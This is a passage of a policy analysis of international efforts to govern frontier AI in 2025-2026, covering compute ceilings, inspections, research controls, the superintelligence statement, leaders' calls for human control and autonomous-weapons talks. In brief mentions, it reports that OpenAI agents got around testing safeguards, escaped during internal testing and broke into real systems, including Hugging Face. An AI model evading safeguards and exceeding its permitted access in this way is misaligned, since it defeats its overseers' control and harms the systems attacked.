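Until it is ready, foreign inspectors would have to work on site. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control for years, and that the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, seismographs and spying instead. It recommends inspecting only the largest clusters, perhaps by checking a few racks at random, to protect trade secrets. That would be easier to negotiate but would leave the smaller clusters in the table unexamined.

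In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a lighter method in which AI companies log how they use their compute and an independent auditor checks the figures. Companies would then limit the share of compute they use to make models more capable. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay runaway AI self-improvement by about a year. On the proposal's website, they concede that basic auditing could not reliably verify a slowdown, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% (Dean and Larsen, 2026).

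If an audit could miss 6% of a company's compute, it is good enough for a slowdown but not for a ban. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, 6% is 6,000 chips, which could reach MIRI's proposed compute ceiling in two days. Such audits have at least begun to look practical. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes how the company divides its compute and its plan to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

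Inference is harder to treat as harmless now than when MIRI published the draft. In 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that running existing models did not obviously speed up the creation of superintelligence, so inspectors mainly had to tell training from inference. AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building their successors, and slow cables would not stop someone from using a lawful model to invent a better training method. To catch that, inspectors would have to look at what people ask models to do, which is far more intrusive than measuring power and network traffic.

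### Interviewing researchers and protecting informants

The draft restricts research as well as training. The research restrictions cover methods that would make general AI models much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training outside registered sites, and better AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this work to supervise and which to prohibit, and no member state could fund, teach or publish the prohibited work. Applied work, such as AI for drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

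A new training method may begin as a few pages of mathematics, which satellites cannot detect, so enforcement would depend on monitoring researchers. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted subjects, keep track of their jobs and place auditors in organisations that might be tempted to continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. Officials could plausibly interview all of them, but not the tens of millions of people with some technical knowledge of AI. Scher and colleagues accept that a few researchers trying a new approach on ordinary computers might escape notice.

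Informants would get much better protection than Ryu Young-joon did when he exposed Hwang's cloning fraud. They could report anonymously, member states would offer them and their families asylum, and no confidentiality agreement could stop them from reporting. Retaliation would violate the treaty. But an engineer on a secret military project may be unable to leave the country to claim asylum. The draft also allows a government to oversee interviews with its country's researchers, supposedly to prevent misconduct, and a researcher who knows of a violation is unlikely to mention it with an official in the room.

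### Inspections and punishments that the accused could veto

A member with credible information about a suspicious site could ask for a challenge inspection. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision, and meanwhile officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year.

However, the council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and at first its only members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft takes the idea of challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention but not its voting rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council vote to stop it. This is a serious flaw because a country that was breaking the treaty could veto the inspection that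 would expose it, whereas vetoing a training run only leaves chips idle and doesn't weaken the halt. Scher and colleagues partly make up for the flaw by having both countries' intelligence agencies check compliance independently, with access to everything the technical body learns. Blocking an inspection would also look very suspicious.

The same difficulty applies to punishing violations. A government accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions, but again only if both of its members agreed.

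A country could still act alone on credible evidence that another was trying to build superintelligence. It would first have to try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in an emergency. If these failed, it could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre, including one in a country that had never joined the treaty. It would have to limit harm to civilians and state publicly what would make it stop, and the council would review the action.

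This threat might work against a small country, at considerable risk, but carrying it out against the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear power. A president who discovered a secret Chinese data centre might well prefer restarting American training to attacking. The treaty would allow withdrawal on 12 months' notice, but a departing country would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and equipment for making advanced chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such rules may not hold. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions.

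### Easier to find than a cloning clinic, for a few years

Even with these weaknesses, inspectors would have a much better chance of finding a frontier training run than a cloning attempt. A site with hundreds of thousands of AI chips uses as much electricity as a small city, while cloning needs only a room in a fertility clinic. Inspectors can also watch the handful of companies that make advanced chips, which they cannot do with every woman who might sell or donate eggs. Cloning is easier to prove afterwards, because a cloned child's DNA provides lifelong evidence. A finished AI model is a file that its owner can copy and hide, so inspectors need to catch the developer before training ends.

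The advantage is shrinking as training methods become more efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, while the draft treaty uses an older estimate of threefold. At the sixfold rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need 1,000 in about two and a half years and 100 in just under four. At the threefold rate, those reductions would take a little over four years and a little over six. If nobody slows the research, dangerous training could be nearly as easy to hide as cloning by the early 2030s.

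### What a fixed limit allows after two years

Better methods also weaken the limit itself. Suppose the treaty takes effect with a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations and methods improve sixfold a year. After one year, a developer who obeys the law can build a model that would have needed 6 × 10²⁴ operations at the start. After two years, the figure is

10²⁴ × 6 × 6 = 3.6 × 10²⁵.

By 2025 only about 30 models had used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in training, the first being GPT-4. So the developer could build a model within two years that would have been at the frontier when the treaty began, without breaking any rule. One year has already passed since MIRI proposed the ceiling.

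Algorithmic progress is less predictable than its steady average suggests. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that AI may take over algorithmic research relatively early, which would speed up progress further.

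A recent disclosure by Anthropic's chief science officer suggests that the efficiency gains have been large. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a user of the discussion site LessWrong called this really bad news for treaties that depend on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more.

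The figure is most damaging to the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, because most of these models would fall below its threshold, though they could still exceed MIRI's much lower ceiling. A frontier developer would probably still struggle to work in secret. Ten thousand H100s would need about four months to perform 10²⁶ operations, and intelligence agencies can probably find a site of that size. A developer also needs compute for experiments before the final run, and Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

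### Lower limits, research controls and tests

The draft lets the head of the technical body lower a limit immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. To keep legal models from becoming more capable, the technical body would have to divide the ceiling by six every year. After two years it would be about 2.8 × 10²² FLOP, which sixteen unregistered H100s could reach in three weeks.

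To make illegal training take two years again, governments would have to register any computing hardware more powerful than about half an H100, which MIRI equates to one to four home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor such machines and think it would be wrong to try. Universities would be affected sooner, because 16 H100s is already about what a well-funded academic laboratory owns.

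Research controls would slow the efficiency gains that weaken a compute ceiling. If they cut the yearly gain from sixfold to 1.5-fold, a ceiling of 10²⁴ would be equivalent to only 2.25 × 10²⁴ after two years, and the technical body would rarely have to change it. A compute treaty therefore needs some control of research if it is to last for decades.

The treaty's restrictions on research would do the most damage to science. Researchers could lose the right to publish or teach their own ideas, and officials would monitor their careers for years. In the United States, the closest precedent is the rule that makes nuclear weapons information secret from the moment anyone creates it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that rule violates freedom of speech.

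Deciding which research to restrict is hard. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to separate work that makes AI more capable from safety research and ordinary products. They concluded that the boundary is too fuzzy to draw exactly, and chose to include some harmless work to avoid missing dangerous work. This is reasonable for a cap on a company's compute, where a mistake means losing some computing time. The same choice would be much harsher in a treaty that requires governments to punish researchers who do forbidden work.

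Under the draft, the technical body could test any model that a developer had declared and recommend lower limits if the model was more capable than expected. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a related limit for companies, based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would agree not to pass a given level until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A limit on loss takes better training methods into account, which a limit on the number of operations does not. But, as Kaplan points out, pretraining loss does not depend on the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so a company could make a model much more capable without changing its loss.

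Testers and inspectors would need access to models and training data that may contain trade secrets, medical records or private messages. The draft would require inspectors to view data under supervision and forbid them to remove it, which would reduce the risk of leaks. Tests would cover only the models that developers declared. If a finished model proved more dangerous than predicted, the technical body could lower the limit for later models, but that model would already exist.

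## The 2025 superintelligence statement: religious and cross-party support

The best-known public call for a prohibition on superintelligence is one sentence of 30 words, far shorter than MIRI's draft treaty, which has many pages of limits, registers and inspection rules. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, launched the statement on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

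### Two conditions and nobody to judge them

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be done "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". Unlike the 2023 letter, which asked for a six-month pause, the statement sets no time limit. It does not mention governments or a treaty.

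Under the statement's wording, the ban is "not lifted before" both conditions hold, but signatories don't commit to ending it then. A person who never wants superintelligence can therefore sign alongside one who wants it built safely.

The superintelligence statement doesn't say how to measure either condition. The National Academies panel at least asked for a scientific review of its proposed cloning ban within five years. The superintelligence statement doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree, and many of the scientists best placed to judge work for the companies that the ban would stop. Public buy-in is even vaguer, because an international ban would affect the publics of many countries, and some might agree to superintelligence while others refused.

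The definition of superintelligence also varies. The statement's introduction describes AI that can outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the institute's press release says "most". A system that beat every human at three-quarters of these tasks would count as superintelligence only under the press release's definition.

These gaps would be serious in a law, but they matter less in a petition that, according to its introduction, is meant to show how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence.

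### Who signed

The Future of Life Institute has counted at least 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 that the campaign group Ekō collected through the same petition. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, written when the count had just passed 50,000, called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

The press release by Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, shows the range of signatories. The AI researchers include Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Steve Bannon, once President Trump's chief strategist, and the broadcaster Glenn Beck signed from the American right. Other signatories include Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, the retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under Bush and Obama. The faith leaders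 include the evangelicals Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI.

Most of the political figures on this list are former officials or media personalities, and none could make commitments on behalf of a government. Costa Rica's coalition at the UN held a narrower range of views, but its members could vote there.

The signatories also disagree about what they signed. Russell said the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. In the same press release Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said experts "want to ban it". Bengio described what scientists must work out "to safely advance toward superintelligence". The actor Stephen Fry thinks superintelligence would by definition be a power people could neither understand nor control. If so, the statement's first condition can never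 be met. Moore called creating superintelligence immoral and "completely unnecessary".

People with these different views can support the same sentence because the views all imply the same conduct today. That would change if a laboratory ever produced good evidence that it could build superintelligence safely. Bengio might then want to go ahead, and Moore presumably would not.

Some serving legislators have taken up the demand. Lord Hunt, a Labour member of the House of Lords and former minister, called on Britain to lead the way to an international moratorium. His *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* cites two precedents: the Chemical Weapons Convention and Britain's rules on in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which it says regulated a powerful technology before it had fully materialised. The IVF precedent is weak, because doctors in England delivered the first IVF baby in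 1978, 12 years before Parliament passed its law on embryos, and that law did not describe the cloning method that produced Dolly.

### What religious bodies ask for

Benanti's signature does not commit the Vatican, whose own documents are more cautious. *Antiqua et Nova*, its January 2025 doctrinal note on artificial and human intelligence, observes that AI can make some choices autonomously and find solutions its programmers did not foresee, which raises "fundamental questions about ethical responsibility and human safety".

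In September, an independent group of experts from many countries and faiths addressed a bolder appeal, *Fraternity in the age of AI*, to Pope Leo XIV and world leaders. That month the Vatican also sponsored a World Meeting on Human Fraternity with a round table on AI, as Religion News Service's *Pope Leo urges 'covenant of humanity'* (2025) reported. Another copy of the appeal, *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility*, lists Benanti first among the drafters. The appeal opposed developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and "clear and broad public consent", nearly the same conditions that the Future of Life Institute published a month later. It also called for a binding treaty and an oversight institution with enforcement powers.

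The Pope did not adopt this demand in his first encyclical (a formal teaching letter), *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026). He called for robust regulation and wanted developers to put the common good before profit, but did not discuss superintelligence. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* found the encyclical's language soft compared with that of the 2025 note, which had discussed catastrophic risk. In *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, Haggstrom considered the silence on existential risk the encyclical's worst flaw.

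Leo has since addressed the subject more directly. On a flight back from France in September 2026, he told journalists that he was not "in panic mode" but took the experts' warnings seriously. According to OSV News' *Pope Leo says AI concerns are real* (2026), he wanted to make sure that AI never reaches a point where it "could destroy humanity or remove humanity from the conversation".

A month later he addressed a meeting co-sponsored by the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics body, and the Future of Life Institute. Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) reports that he considered the ethical principles already known. He said the world lacked institutions to put them into practice, with shared standards, independent oversight and remedies for harm. A government could want all of this and still allow companies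 to build superintelligence. The Holy See had sought the widest ban on offer for cloning, but it has stopped short of calling for the superintelligence ban that the Pope's own adviser supports.

Other religious bodies have mostly asked for limits on particular uses of AI. In June 2026 the World Council of Churches, whose members include Protestant and Orthodox churches, signed a civil society statement on AI in war. The statement calls on companies and states to stop using AI in military "kill chains", the steps from choosing a target to striking it (Ecumenical News, *World churches body signs joint civil society statement on AI in warfare*). In July, Nobel laureates and others signed a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons at an assembly hosted by the Vatican (Religion Watch, *On/File*, 2026).

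The Pontifical Academy for Life launched an older initiative, the Rome Call for AI Ethics, with Microsoft and IBM in 2020. Jewish and Muslim representatives joined in 2023. Signatories promise to follow principles such as transparency, inclusion and impartiality, but the Call does not ban any kind of AI development.

Some churches' concerns about AI go beyond regulation. For *AI Has a God Problem*, Higgins (2026) spoke to Joseph Hutchinson, a Baptist pastor in South Carolina who had tied AI to the Book of Revelation and warned his congregation of about 150 that "AI wants to be God". Hutchinson said that in roughly 50 years of preaching he had heard no greater anxiety about anything, including wars and the economy.

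### Human control, work and children, and the ban

Support for restraining AI can mean at least three things. Some people want human control, meaning that someone can understand, override and switch off AI systems. Unions and parents' groups mostly want rules for products already on sale, such as software used to manage workers or chatbots that act as companions to children. A ban on superintelligence would apply to systems that companies have yet to build.

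People and groups can hold any of these positions without the others. A teachers' union might want chatbots kept away from pupils and have no view on superintelligence, and a researcher who fears superintelligence might be glad to see office work automated.

American unions show the difference between objecting to how AI spreads and objecting to superintelligence itself. In April 2026, union leaders joined Bernie Sanders in attacking "AI oligarchs". Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, called a race without guardrails or protections "reckless and dangerous". But Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) reports that the unions wanted an equitable rollout with workers in control. That demand could be met while laboratories went on to build superintelligence.

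The Future of Life Institute has tried to combine the three positions. Its *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which came out of a meeting in New Orleans in January, contains 33 principles. One repeats the 2025 call for a prohibition almost word for word. Others cover off-switches, monopolies, family life, children's development, privacy and corporate liability.

Organisations endorsing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the G20 Interfaith Forum Association, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America. Pause AI and ControlAI, which campaign for a halt, also endorse it.

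| Text | Main demand | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| *Fraternity in the age of AI*, September 2025 | AI as a tool under human control | Prohibited until two conditions hold |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | The prohibition alone | Prohibited until two conditions hold |
| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, March 2026 | Human control, protection of families and children, company liability | Prohibited until two conditions hold, as one principle of 33 |
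| *Magnifica Humanitas*, May 2026 | Regulation, human dignity, the common good | Not discussed |

The long declaration drew more unions and churches as organisations than the short statement had. But its signatories agree only with the "spirit" of the principles, so their endorsement does not prove that the teachers' union would campaign for a ban on superintelligence, or that Pause AI cares about bailouts.

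The alliance works partly through members supporting each other's causes. More than 40 groups have signed a letter asking Congress to put workers at the centre of federal AI law. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) notes that the Future of Life Institute added its name in May, after the letter was submitted.

### What the polls measure

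When the institute launched the 2025 statement, it published a survey of 2,000 American adults. Of those surveyed, 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the present unregulated development. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so the majority for waiting is too large to be explained by sampling error.

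Tegmark overstated the result when he said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The 95% are everyone who did not choose unregulated development, including people who were unsure and people who would accept a race under some rules.

A second survey, of 1,004 likely US voters on 19 and 20 February 2026, accompanied the Pro-Human declaration. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), more than eight in ten backed human oversight, rejected careless development and wanted companies held accountable. The pollsters asked people to choose between pairs of opposing statements, which tends to produce large majorities when one statement sounds reckless. These figures measure support for human control and liability, so campaigners should not quote them as support for a ban.

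The institute that wants the prohibition commissioned both surveys, which covered only the United States. Respondents who said superintelligence should wait did not have to weigh that against possible drawbacks, such as a delayed cancer drug or a Chinese lead in AI.

### Is there an equivalent of the embryo?

In the cloning talks, governments disagreed about how much a treaty had to forbid because they held different beliefs about the embryo. Members of the AI coalition also hold contested beliefs, but these would split the coalition in the same way only if they changed what the ban would cover.

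The dispute over human uniqueness is the closest to the one over cloning, since both concern who counts as a person. Leo insists that machines are tools and should not have legal status. The September 2025 appeal rules out AI rights altogether. The Pro-Human declaration also rejects legal personhood for AI, but adds that nobody should design systems "such that they deserve personhood". This implies that a machine could deserve personhood, which a firm believer in human uniqueness would deny.

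People can agree to forbid superintelligence without settling whether a machine could be a person. Someone who thinks a machine could never be a person and someone who worries about mistreating one can support a halt to the same training runs. Personhood would divide the coalition only if drafters wrote it into the treaty, and there is a real temptation to do so, since it appears in most of the texts so far.

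Including work in a treaty would be riskier. Häggström rejects the encyclical's view that society should be organised around wage labour even if technology could free people from it, but he would "readily forgive" that for the sake of an alliance against reckless developers. He can overlook the disagreement because an encyclical doesn't bind legislators. A treaty that also restricted the replacement of workers would cover ordinary software in offices and call centres, and would lose signatories who want more of that software. Moore, for example, thinks people "should rapidly develop powerful AI tools" to cure diseases and solve practical problems. The cloning treaty lost support in the same way when the comprehensive camp added research cloning to a ban on cloned births.

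Corporate power falls between the two. Criminal penalties for executives and a rule against monopolies would give companies and free-market conservatives more reasons to oppose a treaty, though they would not change which systems it covers.

The supporters could therefore probably agree on one text, provided it stayed close to the 30 words they have already signed. They have not agreed on a compute ceiling. One as low as MIRI's would stop some of the powerful tools that Moore and others want, and the coalition would then have to decide how much useful AI to give up.

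### The objections

Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that prominent critics in Silicon Valley and the White House call the Future of Life Institute's work "AI doomerism" that will slow innovation and cede ground to China. The objection about China is a good one against an American ban that takes effect without other countries, as the Sanders bill would, but much weaker against a ban that China also accepts. The statement's signatories leave open which of the two they want, so they have no ready answer to the objection.

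Many governments see AI mainly as something their economies need. Hunt complains that countries "desperately compete" for investment from AI companies. At the UN in September 2026, leaders called both for pacing AI and for capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack computers and trained staff. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed both calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute. They are compatible as long as the ban covers only superintelligence, because a clinic doesn't need superintelligence to use a diagnostic program. The lower the limit on AI capability, the more a poor country would have to forgo, and the more it might suspect that the countries with the best existing models were protecting their lead.

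Some supporters would make the opposite objection, that a text without moral language will not last. Kim, for example, wants "clear and morally informed parameters". A ban that rests only on danger loses its basis once engineers remove the danger, or persuade a government that they have, but a moral objection to the technology would remain.

The cloning record supports this argument only where governments shared the moral belief. They agreed that cloning people offends human dignity, and no country in UNESCO's study repealed a ban to allow cloned births. Beliefs about the embryo were no less sincere but were not shared, and Australia and Spain both reversed their positions on research cloning within four years.

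A moral claim in an AI treaty would need to be one that nearly everyone already accepts. The condition of public buy-in comes close, because it implies that nobody should impose superintelligence on people who have not agreed to it. Hardin quotes Aguirre as saying at the launch, "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." A Baptist pastor and an atheist researcher can both make that complaint without agreeing on what a human being is.

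## Two international negotiations on AI in 2026

The faith leaders, scientists and former officials who signed the superintelligence statement could not commit any government to a policy. In 2026, some governments tried to agree that humans must stay in control of frontier AI, and others tried to start work on a treaty on weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision.

### The call from Finland and Norway

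On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a one-page appeal. According to the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the 22 leaders who signed at the launch represented 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The number of countries is often misreported as 22. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates.

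The leaders referred to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real systems, as OpenAI's agents had in July. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", the leaders wrote, and they made three requests:

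- Companies should develop safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing", and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise.
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds.

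The third request comes closest to a treaty, but a government can explore the idea of an institution for years without creating one. The leaders did not ask for a pause or a limit on training.

The leaders' wording also leaves room for disagreement later. They address their request for mandatory testing to companies, although only a government can make testing mandatory, so leaders who want a law and leaders who prefer industry self-regulation could both sign. They also did not say what would count as "human control". The UN's 2005 cloning declaration won its majority with similar ambiguity. This ambiguity does little harm in a political appeal, but someone would have to resolve it before an institution could verify compliance.

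By 25 September the list had grown to 26 countries, including France. The United States, China, Britain, Italy and Poland had not joined. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that Japan and India were also missing.

### The American refusal

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had already argued that voluntary restraint would not be enough. He told reporters on 16 September that isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied pauses would not solve the problem and that "we need more than good intentions", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). In his last address to the General Assembly, on 22 September, he called for the "responsible pacing" of AI, as Aguirre reports. This is a weaker demand than a pause because development could continue, and it does not specify what pace would be responsible.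 Guterres also wanted countries to work towards a shared framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight.

President Trump spoke the same day. China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He promised to encourage the technology rather than restrain it, but said his government would watch it closely.

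Some leaders who wanted more oversight also had other priorities. President Macron said France meant to compete to build frontier models, and that every region should have its own computing power and be able to audit the systems it uses. Brazil's President Lula accused a handful of companies of bypassing the UN. South Korea's President Lee was more worried that the benefits of AI would be shared unevenly. In the cloning talks, several African delegations had pressed for money to fight HIV/AIDS and malaria, and the final declaration mentioned it. Access to computing and expertise could have the same role in an AI agreement, and the Finnish and Norwegian text already includes a promise not to widen the gap between countries.

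On 23 September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council at a meeting convened by France. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. Both men had previously called for slower AI development (ABC News, *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "constrain it with new global governance structure".

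Two of the leading American developers were asking for international rules that their own government refused to discuss. Their request deserves some scepticism, because common standards would also restrain their competitors, and they risk little by asking for rules that Washington is certain to block. But it weakens the argument that governments would be imposing controls on an industry that considers them unnecessary.

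The Security Council could in principle act without a treaty. In 2004 it adopted resolution 1540, which requires every state to keep weapons of mass destruction out of the hands of terrorists and other non-state groups. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a resolution, so the Council could not adopt a similar resolution on AI while the United States held this view.

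### What China has offered

At the same meeting, China called for shared global governance of AI, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). This was consistent with its July 2025 proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization and its usual argument that developing countries should have a say in the rules and access to the technology. But China did not sign the Finnish and Norwegian call.

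One explanation is that China would accept rules from a body it had helped to design, but saw no reason to endorse a text that others had written. A less generous explanation is that American opposition lets China support governance in general without saying which training runs it would give up. Both are plausible, and only China's response to a specific proposal, with limits and inspectors, would show which is closer to the truth. China was much more precise in the cloning talks. It wanted to ban cloned births but allow supervised research on cloned embryos, so other delegations knew what treaty it could sign.

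### Paris and the Manchester Compact

A second group of governments met in Paris in November, this time with companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states, including Britain, France, Japan and Canada, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The United States and China are again missing, as are Google and Meta.

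The Paris Declaration goes further than the September call in one respect. Developers promised to have a way of shutting down their models during training and internal use, whereas the call mentioned only tests before release. This is a useful addition because OpenAI's agents escaped during internal testing. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. But the declaration does not mention an international institution or capability thresholds. The parties say only that they see value in exploring whether a "cooperation mechanism" for reporting incidents would help. The organisers gained the support of Britain, Japan and several important companies, but the declaration contains less that could be developed into a treaty.

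Three days after the Paris meeting, Britain and Norway agreed to cooperate on AI security, international governance and other subjects, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. Countries would agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will pursue the compact when it chairs the G20 group of major economies in 2027.

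The G20 is a sensible place to negotiate on AI, because the United States and China both belong to it. But its leaders cannot make binding law, and they issue joint statements by consensus, so the American government could insist on removing anything that resembles a global governance structure. Finland and Norway, which started the September initiative, are not members.

Burnham also wants agreement on international principles before Britain passes its own AI law, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In September, a parliamentary committee had asked for a bill. With cloning, Britain legislated first. On 4 December 2001, Parliament made it a crime to implant a cloned embryo, eight days before the General Assembly set up its committee on a treaty.

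There is a reasonable case for seeking international agreement before legislating. Britain lost nothing by banning cloning, while a strict AI law that no other country copied might persuade companies to invest elsewhere. But the G20 may take years to agree on anything useful, and meanwhile the Trump administration would have some influence over when Britain legislates. Britain could avoid this by passing a limited law now. For example, it could require independent tests before a company sells a frontier model to British customers. Companies would have to comply wherever they had trained the model. Other governments could also copy the law if it worked.

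Aguirre's recommendations for the Future of Life Institute include a tougher version of this idea. He wants every country to close its market to companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. This would give countries without frontier laboratories leverage that opponents of research cloning never had, since British scientists did not need customers in Costa Rica. The European Union would have much more leverage than Moldova, and the measure would not affect a model that a company used only internally.

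### Autonomous weapons: one objection is enough

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human decisions once someone has activated it. States have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols.

The members of the CCW decide matters of substance by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal to begin negotiations even if a large majority supports it. The UN's Sixth Committee also preferred consensus, but it could vote, and in 2003 it postponed the cloning treaty by 80 votes to 79.

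Members can still reach agreement under this rule. In 1995 they adopted a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. The protocol left armies free to use lasers for other purposes, such as measuring distances. It was narrow in much the same way as the cloning ban France and Germany wanted, and the United States, Russia and China all joined it.

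Autonomous weapons are harder to restrict by treaty because several armies already want them. Campaigners count more than 100 states in favour of a binding treaty. Many of these states support prohibiting weapons that people cannot properly control or that are meant to attack people, and regulating the rest. In early September 2026 more than 70 states declared that they were ready to begin negotiations in November, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). The CCW's members had already agreed by consensus on draft elements for an agreement.

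Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations, but the conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without accepting their proposal. Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules.

Activists blamed military powers such as Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. Russia has long argued that the existing laws of war are sufficient, and the United States has generally preferred non-binding guidelines. China has said it supports a ban, but it has defined the forbidden weapons so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. One of its conditions is that nobody could stop the weapon once it was launched. Unlike the cloning votes, a consensus decision doesn't record each government's choice,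 so a state that disliked the seven countries' proposal could help weaken it and still join the final agreement.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she conceded that people could take a more pessimistic view. Her view is defensible because the main military powers are still taking part and delegates can keep drafting. But Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, and the members have now given themselves another two years without deciding whether the result will be binding.

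### What it would cost to leave the forum

In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), the institute's Max Tegmark blamed the consensus rule and urged frustrated states to take the subject "to an assembly where their voices will be heard". They could do this in two ways, both of which have precedents. A majority could start negotiations through the General Assembly, which voted by 166 to 3 in December 2024 to hold its own consultations on autonomous weapons, or willing governments could hold their own conference.

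| Treaty | How states negotiated it | Important states that stayed outside |
|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Canada led separate talks after the CCW produced only weak limits | United States, Russia, China, India |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | Norway led separate talks after the CCW stalled | United States, Russia, China, India |
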